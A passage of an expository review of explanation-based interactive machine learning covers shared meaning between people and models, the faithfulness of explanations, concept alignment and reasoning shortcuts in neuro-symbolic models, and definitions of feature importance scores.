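# Shared meaning between people and machines in explanation-based interaction

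## How people and models exchange explanations

In explanation-based interaction, a machine-learning model explains its predictions, a person corrects the explanation, and the system changes the model to fit the correction. This works only if the explanation has the same meaning for the person and the system. The practice grew out of two fields that developed mostly separately. Explainable AI builds tools that show people how a model arrives at its output, and interactive machine learning lets people steer a model while it learns. Lay people have used explanation-based interaction to adapt spam filters to their own mail, and scientists have used it to stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant parts of a picture.

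### A husky, a wolf and the snow

*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023), an overview of the field, illustrates the loop of explanation and correction with a classifier that sorts photographs into huskies and wolves. The classifier receives a photograph of a husky in the snow and outputs "wolf". Next to the label, the screen shows the photograph with the region that counted most towards the output highlighted, which is the snow behind the dog. The person replies with the right label, "husky", and marks the snow as irrelevant. The system then retrains the model, for instance on copies of the photograph in which random values replace the snow, so that the background no longer helps to predict the label.

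The mark over the snow points to the reason for the error, so it also applies to photographs that the classifier labels correctly for the same bad reason. A corrected label alone would have shown only that the classifier got one photograph wrong, and anything in the picture could have caused that error.

The classifier comes from an older experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately made it bad by training it on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen the highlighted regions, three still trusted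 it and 25 mentioned snow. The students did not correct the classifier, so the experiment covers only the half of the loop in which the system gives the person an explanation.

On 60 further photographs in that experiment, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The students called this feature "snow", but the classifier may have picked up something closer to a bright patch low in the frame, and nobody can tell the two apart using winter photographs. It would probably have labelled a husky on pale sand as a wolf too.

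*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) divides each round of interaction into a debugging session and an update step. In the debugging session, the system shows its predictions and explanations for several items, and the person points out the features it is using improperly. In the update step, the system changes the model to fit all the corrections. This process is mainly aimed at models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a classifier for X-ray scans can reach high accuracy by relying on background cues that happen to accompany a diagnosis. Highlighting the parts of a scan that the classifier relied on may reveal this problem even though its accuracy score does not.

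### Four kinds of explanation

Highlighted pixels are one of several kinds of explanation. Teso and colleagues sort the explanations such systems use into four kinds, and illustrate all four with a model that decides loan applications.

An importance score, also called an attribution, measures how much one input feature, such as a word or a pixel, counted in a prediction. For a loan decision, the screen might show the relative importance of the applicant's job, salary and age. The highlighted snow shows the same kind of score on a picture. Some methods compute the scores by measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Others fit a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near the case in question and take the scores from the simple model. The natural reply is to adjust a score, for example by saying that age should not count here or that salary should count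 for more.

A system can also justify a decision by pointing to its training data. For example, it can explain that it approved a loan because the application resembles an earlier one that the bank approved. Deleting each past case in turn, retraining the model and comparing the results would show which cases mattered, but this takes too long for large models, so systems approximate it. A person can object that the earlier application was labeled incorrectly, or that the label was correct but the two applicants are not alike in any way that should matter.

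Rules describe how a model treats many applicants at once, such as "approve if the salary is above 50,000 and the age is above 24." A person can respond by editing the rules, perhaps raising the age limit, deleting a clause about gender or adding a requirement that the applicant has a job. One edit changes the outcome for everyone the clause covers, and the person can roughly predict its effect. The effect of editing an importance score is much harder to predict. A person who halves the weight of "age" on one application cannot tell how that will affect the next.

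A concept is a named property more abstract than the raw inputs, such as "red", "has a hooked beak" or, for a loan applicant, "is a professional". A concept-based model first predicts concepts and then computes its answer from them, so a person can intervene in two places. If the model wrongly predicts that an applicant is not a professional, the person can overwrite that value, which is called a concept correction. They can also object to how much being a professional counts in the decision.

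People can send back more than these four formats suggest. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists the options, from plain labels to edited rules and free text. A doctor might use sliders to record that a raised white blood cell count weighed 0.8 in a diagnosis, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. The doctor might also add a property the model lacked, such as "irregular heart rhythm", and point to the stretch of the heart trace that shows it. As replies become freer, it takes more work to establish what they refer to, and with free text even identifying the new terms is a problem.

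### When an explanation has several meanings

Teso and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is easy to read but leaves it unclear what to do. An image classifier highlights a red sports car to explain its prediction. The same pixels would be highlighted whether the prediction depends on there being a car in the picture, on the car being a sports car, or on the car being red.

The right correction depends on what the classifier should ignore about the car. If it wrongly relies on colour, it should be trained on pictures of the same car in blue and grey under the same label. Those pictures don't help if it wrongly relies on the sporty shape, which calls for training on pictures of vans and family cars. If no car should count at all, the correction is to blank out the car. A person who can only mark pixels cannot choose between these corrections. If they mark the car as irrelevant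 because they want the classifier to ignore its colour, they have in effect told it to ignore the whole car.

This exchange lacks shared semantics, the state in which the person and the system attach the same, or similar enough, meaning to the explanations they exchange. For the system, meaning consists of how the method computes the explanation and what the update step does with a correction, neither of which requires a mind. For the person, it consists of what they conclude from the explanation and what they intend by their reply.

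Whether two concepts are similar enough depends on the task. For a classifier used only on winter photographs, "snow" and "bright patch at the bottom" are interchangeable, and a correction phrased in terms of one also works for the other. They stop being interchangeable if the classifier is also used on beach photographs, where the bright patch may be sand.

Common ground, the understanding that two partners in a conversation build and maintain, is a related but more demanding idea. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) look back on their part in an explainable AI research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They first treated explanations as displays of a model's workings, and ended up treating them as a medium through which a person and a system collaborate. They argue that a system would need some model of what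 the person has in mind to collaborate in this way. Shared semantics requires less, since two parties can use a word the same way without tracking each other's beliefs.

### Faithfulness, ease of reading and trust

Researchers measure several other qualities of explanations, but a good result on one of them does not necessarily show that the person and the system understand each other.

The most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed, whether or not anyone understands it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would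 not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by learning from the highlights which answers to trust, but the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

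Faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, and each test relies on an assumption. Some researchers assume that models with identical predictions reason identically, so they reject a method that explains two such models differently. Others assume that an explanation should stay nearly the same when the input and output barely change. A third test, erasure, checks whether the output changes when the words with the highest importance scores are deleted and stays the same when those with the lowest are deleted. This makes sense if each word contributes independently of the others, which is doubtful in language. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that complete faithfulness is out of reach because an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models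 with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with verdicts that can vary across tasks and models.

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) used explanations from two kinds of model simple enough to inspect completely, which ensured that the explanations were faithful. They asked 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, to judge one statement about what each explanation conveyed and another about something it left open. For a chart of how the prediction changes with two features, 85% were right about what the chart conveyed. For the statements about what an explanation left open, no more than 39% were right on any of the four types tested. The two types that people understood best were also among the most misread, so ease of reading is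 a poor guide to shared meaning and may even hinder it.

The opposite case is an explanation that people understand but that is false. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that used race and gender to make bail decisions. They then generated a short set of if-then rules that imitated its outputs but left out race and gender and mentioned features that experts would expect, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the classifier's own. Nothing suggests that the experts misread the rules, which do leave out race even though the classifier used it. The rules could imitate the classifier because other features are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's predictions in every case and still mislead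 in this way, which undermines the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning.

Trust can therefore rise because of a false explanation, and it can fall when understanding improves, as it did among the students who learned about the snow. Teso and colleagues find that user studies give fair support to the idea that explanations help people withdraw trust from a faulty model, but less to the idea that they help people trust a good one. Satisfaction is no better a measure than trust. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received useful explanations made an average error of 2.52 per selection in the test phase, compared with 3.05 for people who received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who received none. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice phase.

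### Where agreement can fail

In discussing the field's open problems, Teso and colleagues write that agreement between user and machine on the semantics of explanations is perhaps the most critical element for successful interaction of this kind. Such agreement is hard to reach because conveying the meaning of an explanation to users is difficult, and the meaning is "often unclear or brittle to begin with". This is the hedged judgement of researchers who know the field well. They did not run an experiment that ranks agreement above, say, annotator quality or training method. But the need for agreement does explain why more transparency has not been enough, since a system can disclose a lot about itself in terms that its user interprets differently.

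Problems can start with the explanation method itself. Some methods produce very different explanations after a slight change to the input, the model or the method's own settings, which leaves people hardly any stable meaning to learn. Even the coefficients of a linear model, commonly read as the importance of each feature, support that reading only when the features are independent of one another, and salary and job seldom are. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) point out that Ribeiro and colleagues cut images into regions with ready-made software that takes no account of how the classifier decides. The outline of the "snow" in the husky picture therefore doesn't depend on the classifier. Teso and colleagues note that when an explanation is unfaithful, the person may waste effort correcting a flaw that exists only in the explanation.

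Even when an explanation method is sound and well defined, readers can still misread the explanation. Every explanation has a scope, the set of questions about the model that a reader can answer from it, but the scope rarely appears on the screen. An out-of-scope reading is a conclusion that the explanation does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a decision on a credit card limit. The participants mostly read the information they were shown correctly. When they wanted to know something it did not cover, they often made a plausible guess about how the explanation worked, without noticing that they were guessing. Giving them further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake.

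Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the same kind of slip also appears in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026). Five people used a dashboard to answer a question about one patient, and all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model across all patients. Two of them said the question could be read either way.

Agreement can also break down when the model acts on a person's reply to its explanation. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that a history of asthma lowers it, probably because patients with asthma get prompt and aggressive treatment. This model adds up one curve per feature, plus some curves for pairs of features, and a doctor can set the asthma term to zero. The doctor sees the same term that the model uses in its calculation, so the edit does what it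 appears to do. With a deep neural network, the person sees a simpler model that approximates the network, and the network may contain no part that corresponds to "asthma" in the simpler model. Weld and Bansal doubt that anyone will ever find a general method for translating edits to the simpler model into changes to the network, since many different changes to the network could produce the same change in the simpler model.

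Even a single click can be misinterpreted. Dix and colleagues observe that an expert who rejects an explanation may mean that the answer is right but the reason is wrong, while a novice who approves one may mean only that it was helpful. A system that treats both clicks as judgments of the model's reasoning will wrongly take the novice's approval as evidence that the reasoning was correct.

Ferguson and colleagues asked crowd workers to improve an aircraft detector that had been given a single example of its target. The workers had to choose which of five features should count against the target. They chose well 38% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The bad choices offset the good ones so much that the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.006 on average. People who knew something about the system seemed to do better. This is consistent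 with either a failure of shared meaning or a lack of skill, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### What the evidence can show

Research on these failures comes in several forms, and few studies cover the whole loop. Theoretical work states conditions under which a person's word can name something inside a model, or proves what people can and cannot infer from an importance score. Its conclusions hold wherever its assumptions do, but real models and readers may not meet those assumptions. Tests on models, which need no human participants, can reveal that a variable labelled "hooked beak" also carries information about something else, or that overwriting it makes the model's answer worse, but not whether a user would notice.

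Experiments measure the conclusions that people draw from charts, scores and, with language models, written explanations. Most of them do not update the model afterwards. Trials in which people correct a model's explanations come closest to a full exchange, but they often simulate either the person or the model. Pesenti and colleagues gave 713 people six seconds per blurred photograph to check a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and to move the box if it was in the wrong place. The corrections were generally good, but no classifier had produced the boxes, and the instructions had told participants what a correct box looked like. The study shows that people can give accurate corrections once the meaning of an explanation is settled. It was not designed to test how that meaning gets settled or whether the corrections would have improved a real model.

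Other trials retrain a real model and measure whether it improves. An improvement is good evidence that the person's correction helped, though it may have helped for reasons the person didn't have in mind. Studies of building a common vocabulary address meaning directly by letting people and systems work out together which properties to name and what each name covers.

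## Theory: when a person's word can name a model's concept

A person can use the word "snow" to correct a model only if the model contains something that corresponds to snow. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) sets out conditions under which a model does. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and small worked cases, with no experiments.

In this framework, factors in the world, written G, cause an input X, such as a photograph. The factors might include the material on the ground, the light and the species of the animal. A machine encodes X as a list of variables M, and a person describes X with concepts H, such as "snow" or "red".

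G and H can differ considerably. The biological processes that ripen an apple are among the causes of its appearance, but few people have a concept for them. They do have a concept for its redness, which is useful to notice. A colour-blind person may have no concept for the difference between two wavelengths that both affect the picture. A machine whose variables matched the true causes of every photograph could therefore still be unintelligible to its user. Communication depends on the match between M and H.

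A concept-based model computes its answer from named variables, and these variables have to match H. Other systems leave the model unchanged and use a separate tool to extract concepts from its internal state. In those systems, the extracted concepts have to match H, whether or not they are faithful to what the model computed.

### Turning one knob at a time

Marconato and colleagues describe matching names to variables as a game, which they call name transfer. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's variables. They turn the colour knob from yellow to red, leave the other knobs alone and watch the display. If only one variable changes, the person can call it "colour". In practice, turning a knob means showing the machine inputs that differ in a single respect, such as the same cup in yellow, orange and red.

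In causal modelling, a forced change of this kind is called an intervention and is written do(colour = red). It is needed because concepts often occur together in ordinary photographs, so watching the display as they are shown would not reveal which concept a variable tracks. In the husky-and-wolf training photographs, for instance, a variable that tracked wolves would also have tracked snow, but a photograph of a wolf on grass separates the two.

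The game works if the machine's variables satisfy two conditions, which together define concept alignment. For each named machine variable Mⱼ there must be one human concept Hᵢ such that

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ),

where μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is random noise that has nothing to do with the other concepts.

The first condition, D1, is that Mⱼ depends on Hᵢ alone. Once Hᵢ has a fixed value h, forcing any other concept to any other value leaves the distribution of Mⱼ as it was:

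p(Mⱼ | do(Hᵢ = h)) = p(Mⱼ | do(Hᵢ = h, other concepts = any values)).

This also applies to factors the person has no word for. A variable named "colour" must not change when the object moves across the picture. If it does, it carries information that its name does not cover, which is concept leakage. D1 does allow duplicates. One variable may hold a temperature in Celsius and another the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and the person can call both "temperature".

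The second condition, D2, is that Mⱼ, averaged over the noise Nⱼ, either always increases or always decreases as Hᵢ increases. Formally, the average of μⱼ(h′, Nⱼ) is greater than the average of μⱼ(h, Nⱼ) for every h′ > h, or smaller for every h′ > h. The person can then predict whether increasing Hᵢ further will raise or lower Mⱼ on average.

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, an existing concept in research on how machines represent data. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables carries information about at most one factor. If Mⱼ depends only on colour and noise, then fixing the colour determines its distribution, whatever happens to the shape. Conversely, if Mⱼ depends on both colour and shape, then some change of shape will shift its distribution while the colour stays fixed, and some change of colour will shift it while the shape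 stays fixed, so fixing one concept does not shield Mⱼ from changes in the other.

The equivalence covers only D1's ban on mixing. D1 also requires at least one variable for every concept the person wants to name, which disentanglement as the paper defines it does not guarantee. For example, two variables that both encode colour are perfectly disentangled, but neither encodes shape.

Even with a variable for every concept, disentanglement is too weak for name transfer. It restricts which concept a variable depends on but not how, so μⱼ may scramble the values in any way.

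### Three encodings of the same objects

Suppose that a person describes simple objects by two concepts. Colour runs from 0 (yellow) to 3 (red), and shape runs from 0 (a square) to 3 (a circle), with rounder and rounder corners in between. Three machines encode the same objects in two variables each:

- Swapped and rescaled: M₁ = 10 × shape, and M₂ = 6 − 2 × colour.
- Summed: M₁ = colour + shape, and M₂ = colour − shape.
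- Shuffled: M₁ turns the colours 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 0, 3, 1, and M₂ = shape.

The table shows the display when the person turns the colour knob with the shape at 1, and then the shape knob with the colour at 2.

| Encoding | M₁, colour 0 to 3 | M₂, colour 0 to 3 | M₁, shape 0 to 3 | M₂, shape 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped and rescaled | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
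| Summed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 0, −1 |
| Shuffled | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The swapped encoding is aligned, though it looks odd. Only M₂ responds to colour, and it falls steadily as the object gets redder. The summed encoding fails D1, since both variables respond to both knobs. The shuffled encoding satisfies D1, because only M₁ responds to colour, but fails D2, because M₁ falls, rises and falls again.

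These differences matter once the person tries to correct something. Suppose they want the machine to treat an object with colour 2 and shape 1 as one step less red. In the swapped encoding, they raise M₂ from 2 to 4, which gives colour 1 and leaves the shape alone. In the summed encoding, the object has M₁ = 3 and M₂ = 1. If they believe M₁ means colour and lower it to 2, the object's colour becomes 1.5 and its shape 0.5, so it is squarer as well as yellower. In the shuffled encoding, M₁ is 3. Lowering it to 2 makes the object pure yellow, and lowering it to 1 makes it fully red.

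With only four colours, a person could manage quite well by keeping a small table of the shuffled values, but a table would not help with a scrambled continuous scale. Marconato and colleagues choose D2 as a cautious requirement that covers rescaling and gentle curves, and they let designers tighten it for particular applications.

### Concepts in blocks and concepts with causes

Some human concepts have no natural order, and some take more than one number to express. A machine may represent shape (square, ellipse or heart) with three on-off variables. It may also represent an object's position by an angle and a distance, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. In both cases, no single variable matches a single concept.

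For such cases, Marconato and colleagues sort the variables into blocks and transfer names block by block. Each machine block may depend on only one block of human concepts, though variables may mix freely inside it. Two requirements replace the one that the map move in a single direction. The map for each block must be invertible, so that it loses no information, and simple enough for the person to anticipate its effects. Rotating and rescaling an object's position would probably meet both requirements. A more elaborate warping of the plane can also be invertible but impossible to follow in one's head. Whether a map is simple enough can't be determined from the equations, since it depends on the user's knowledge and patience, so Marconato and colleagues leave that question to user studies.

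Concepts can also influence one another. Heating a metal bar from 20 to 900 degrees turns it from grey to red, and anyone who knows this will expect a machine's "colour" to change with its "temperature". Suppose the machine has one variable for each concept and both are aligned. If someone heats the real bar and takes a new photograph, both variables change correctly.

Now suppose the person leaves the photograph unchanged and overwrites the machine's temperature variable with 900. If the machine computes temperature and colour from the picture independently of each other, the colour variable stays grey. Every variable has the right name, but the machine's colour for a bar at 900 degrees differs from the one the person would expect.

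The machine's causal model is a causal abstraction of the person's if two ways of working out the effects of an intervention agree for every possible intervention. In the first, the person works out the consequences from what they know about metal, then translates the result into machine variables. In the second, they translate the intervention first, then use the machine's causal links to work out the consequences. When the person changes the temperature in this example, the first way gives 900 and red and the second gives 900 and grey, so the machine's model is not a causal abstraction of the person's.

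Name transfer checks only how the machine's variables change when the person's concepts change, whereas a concept correction changes a machine variable directly. Alignment can therefore ensure that a person reads an explanation correctly without ensuring that their correction has the effect they expect. Whether a missing link between machine variables does harm depends on what the person wants. Someone fixing a bad temperature estimate may want the colour to stay the same, but someone asking what would happen if the temperature changed gets a wrong answer.

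### How many examples it takes to match the names

Marconato and colleagues also argue that alignment saves a lot of annotation. They consider a tool that learns to translate a model's internal state into l yes-or-no concepts, using examples for which a person has supplied the concept values. They write that the tool may need up to 2ˡ examples if an arbitrary one-to-one map connects the internal states to the concepts, but only a number proportional to l if the internal state is aligned.

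A small case confirms the larger figure. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, and there are 40,320 ways to match them one-to-one with eight internal states. When the map has no pattern, each example reveals only one pairing, so the tool needs seven examples and gets the eighth pairing by elimination. For l concepts it needs 2ˡ − 1 examples, which is 1,023 for ten concepts and more than a million for twenty.

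When the three concepts are aligned, each machine variable follows one concept, either directly or with its values reversed, so only 48 matchings are possible. To find the right matching, the person can show one starting example and then one more for each concept with only that concept flipped. This takes four examples for three concepts, or 21 for twenty. Flipping several concepts at once can take fewer. If every concept has its own on-off pattern across the examples, each machine variable's pattern shows which concept it follows, and six well-chosen examples are enough for twenty concepts.

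The weak point of the argument is that "unaligned" covers everything from a mild mixture to complete disorder, and the figure of 2ˡ applies only to complete disorder. Suppose that each machine variable shows whether the number of concepts present in some group is odd or even. This encoding badly violates D1, yet a tool designed for such encodings could work out all the groups from l + 1 examples, the same number needed in the aligned case when changing one variable at a time. The need for many more examples comes from the lack of a usable pattern, which misalignment alone does not imply. Trained networks are seldom patternless lookup tables, so 2ˡ is best read as an upper bound rather than an estimate of what a real system would need.

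### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Training a model harder on its task need not give it the right concepts, as the three encodings show. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is in the redder half of the scale, with colour 2 or 3. A model with the swapped encoding can answer yes when M₂ is at most 2, one with the summed encoding when M₁ + M₂ is at least 4, and one with the shuffled encoding when M₁ is odd. All three are right about every object, so no accuracy score can distinguish them.

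Marconato and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that if the part of a network that produces concepts is flexible enough, models with intelligible and unintelligible concepts can reach the same accuracy on both training and test data. Getting intelligible concepts therefore requires a criterion besides accuracy. Designers have tried rewarding models for using few concepts at a time or for comparing inputs with stored examples, but it is unclear how these preferences relate to human understanding.

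In the colour example, each model could adapt its final rule to its own encoding. Neuro-symbolic models prevent this by using fixed rules, written by people, to compute the answer from concepts that a neural network predicts. These models can still fall into a reasoning shortcut, in which the network predicts the wrong concepts but the rules still produce the right answers.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the problem, gives the standard example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian gets the action right every time, but its explanation for stopping will cite a red light even when there is only a pedestrian. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance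 will drive on with people in the road.

The same overview gives a smaller example, in which a picture shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether they differ. The rule is fixed and correct. A single network identifies each digit separately and is trained only on the final answer. Suppose it learns to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

| True digits | Network's output | Differ? True answer / model's answer | Sum: true answer / model's answer |
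|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no / no | 0 / 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes / yes | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes / yes | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no / no | 2 / 0 |

The model reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, yet all its answers are correct. More data would not help, because the table already contains every possible picture. This swap is the only shortcut available to a network that identifies the digits separately, because a network that labelled every digit 0, or every digit 1, would never detect a difference.

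A network that takes in both digits at once has more freedom. It can output either equal pair for the picture "0, 0" and either equal pair for "1, 1", which makes four possibilities. The two unequal pictures also allow four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In general, when k combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of possible mappings by kᵏ. If a car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, then seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and a fully flexible network has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 possible shortcuts.

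These are counts of what a network could learn without losing accuracy, and training may still lead to the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that shortcuts have appeared repeatedly in benchmark tests, but that it is hard to tell how often they occur in real applications.

### What rules shortcuts out

One remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to ask for the sum of the two digits. The swapped network then turns 0 + 0 into 2 and loses accuracy, and no shortcut remains as long as the network identifies each digit separately. The overview summarises work from 2023 that gives a sufficient condition for tasks of this type. If one network handles every item, and inputs whose items all have the same value lead to a different answer for each value, then driving the error on the answers towards zero also drives the error on the concepts towards zero. Sums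 meet this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ. The question "do they differ?" fails it because the answer for two equal digits is always no.

According to the overview, He and Li proved in 2025 that a model can learn the right concepts from answers alone if and only if the rules and the data allow exactly one consistent assignment of concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and gives procedures for checking and repairing a task. In this line of work, a task is quickly shown to have a shortcut if swapping two concept values can turn one consistent assignment into another.

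A task can pass this check and still be unsafe, as the game of rock, paper, scissors shows. Suppose a model has to learn the three hand signs only from who won each round. If it swapped rock and paper, it would get the winner wrong whenever the two met, so the results rule out a swap. But it can label rock as "paper", paper as "scissors" and scissors as "rock" and still get every winner right.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study the harder case in which the model learns the rule along with the concepts, as most concept-based models do. They assume that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. They also require that the model's final step, from concepts to answer, never becomes more confident by spreading probability over combinations of concepts that give different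 answers. They prove that under these conditions, if there are no clear-cut shortcuts (ones that always give the same output for the same concepts), every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule.

In this theorem, "intended" allows the model to reorder its concepts and to relabel each concept's values in any reversible way, provided the learned rule undoes the relabelling. The shuffled colour encoding would therefore count as intended, although it fails D2. The theorem guarantees only that someone with a translation table could read the model, which is less than the alignment that Marconato, Passerini and Teso ask for.

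A count of zero shortcuts is also hard to reach. Bortolotti and colleagues consider the task of saying whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd or even. They count 64 shortcuts when the model is given the rule and about 100,000 when it has to learn the rule. Their tests, which used digits from 0 to 9, are consistent with this. A model that had the correct rule and learned from sums scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits, where 1 is perfect. When the same model learned only from whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.43 on the digits. A related model that also had to learn the rule scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.07 on the digits.

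A model can get the odd-or-even task right by treating all odd digits as one value and all even digits as another. Giving these values better names afterwards cannot fix this, because the model does not distinguish a 3 from a 7.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and the number of labels needed depends on the network's design. In the two-digit example, a network that identifies each digit separately has only one shortcut, and a single labelled digit excludes it. A network that processes both digits together can get three of the four pictures right and the last one wrong, so a person has to label all four. Four is 2ˡ for two concepts, so this small but real task reaches the upper limit from the annotation argument. The overview also notes that, in the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labelling every combination of concepts.

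Labelled concepts do not guarantee the right rule either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on the odd-or-even task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. The model scored 0.01 on the answers without digit labels or extra training, and 0.40 when every digit was labelled during training. Adding training on how the true digits determine the answer raised the score to 0.97. A model can get the training pairs right by subtracting one parity from the other, but this fails when the order is reversed. A person might interpret every digit in such a model's explanations correctly and still be wrong about how the model uses the digits to reach its answer.

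Where shortcuts remain, the model's probabilities could at least show which of its concepts are doubtful. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a shortcut as a relabelling α of the concepts c that leaves the output of the rule β unchanged, so that β(α(c)) = β(c). The combinations of concepts that such relabellings connect form a confusion set. The data do not favour any member of the set, so the model should give them all equal probability. For the picture "1, 0" in the two-digit task, a network that identifies digits separately should give a probability of one half to "1, 0" and one half to "0, 1". A person who saw this even split would know that a label is worth supplying.

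Most current models do not behave like this. Many predict each concept independently. If such a model gives each digit a probability of one half, it also gives a probability of one quarter to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single member of the set, and it becomes confident about concepts that may be wrong.

### What alignment leaves open

Marconato, Passerini and Teso do not claim that alignment is sufficient for understanding. A reader can still misinterpret an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts because of inattention, confusion or too much information, and their theory does not cover how explanations are displayed.

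Alignment does not have to be perfect, either. People communicate well enough with words whose meanings they only roughly agree on, and one proposal is to let each application set its own limit on mismatch. Only the concepts that appear in the explanations need to match. A classifier that sorts apples into ripe and unripe may need a good match for "red" and none for "blue". But as with "snow" and the bright patch, a match that was good enough for apples may fail when someone applies the classifier to plums.

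Checking alignment is difficult even for a narrow purpose. Existing measures can test D1 and D2 when the concepts vary independently, but no known measure appears to suit concepts that influence each other, such as temperature and colour. The tests also need examples labelled with the person's own concepts. Concept labels usually come from public datasets, crowd workers or language models, and a model can match those labels closely even when its user means something different by the same word.

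Alignment is defined relative to a particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient, so the same machine variable can be aligned for one and not for the other. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from the actual user, ideally for the concepts that match worst. They leave open how to find those concepts before the user has labelled everything.

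## Theory: what an importance score says about a model

Importance scores are assigned to raw inputs, such as an applicant's salary, which seems to avoid the problem of matching names to variables. People and machines can still differ on what a score means, because "importance" has at least four definitions in common use. The same input can be important by one definition and unimportant by another.

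### Four definitions of importance

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. The coefficient of salary, for example, is how much the output changes if salary rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. The coefficient depends on the unit, so switching from euros to thousands of euros makes it 1,000 times larger without changing the model's predictions.

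For nonlinear models, the nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input moves slightly from its current value. Suppose a loan model's score rises steadily with salary and levels off at 50,000. For an applicant who earns 90,000, the gradient for salary is zero because a small raise or pay cut would not change the score, even though the salary is the reason the score is high. LIME, the method that highlighted the snow in the husky experiment, uses larger changes. It randomly varies the input, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as the importance scores.

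The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to a model, it divides the gap between this output and the average output among the inputs. The computation reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far the expected output moves at each step, and averages each input's steps over all possible orders. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

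where the sum runs over every set S of other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. SHAP is the best-known tool for estimating these values. In the loan example, salary gets a positive value as long as some applicants earn less than 50,000.

The fourth definition yields a set of inputs instead of a number. The current values of the inputs in the set guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and removing any member would break the guarantee. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

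### Why coefficients need independent inputs

A short calculation shows why coefficients measure importance only when the inputs are independent. Suppose that people with higher salaries also tend to have more senior jobs. The expected difference in output between applicants whose salaries differ by one unit is then

coefficient of salary + coefficient of seniority × expected difference in seniority.

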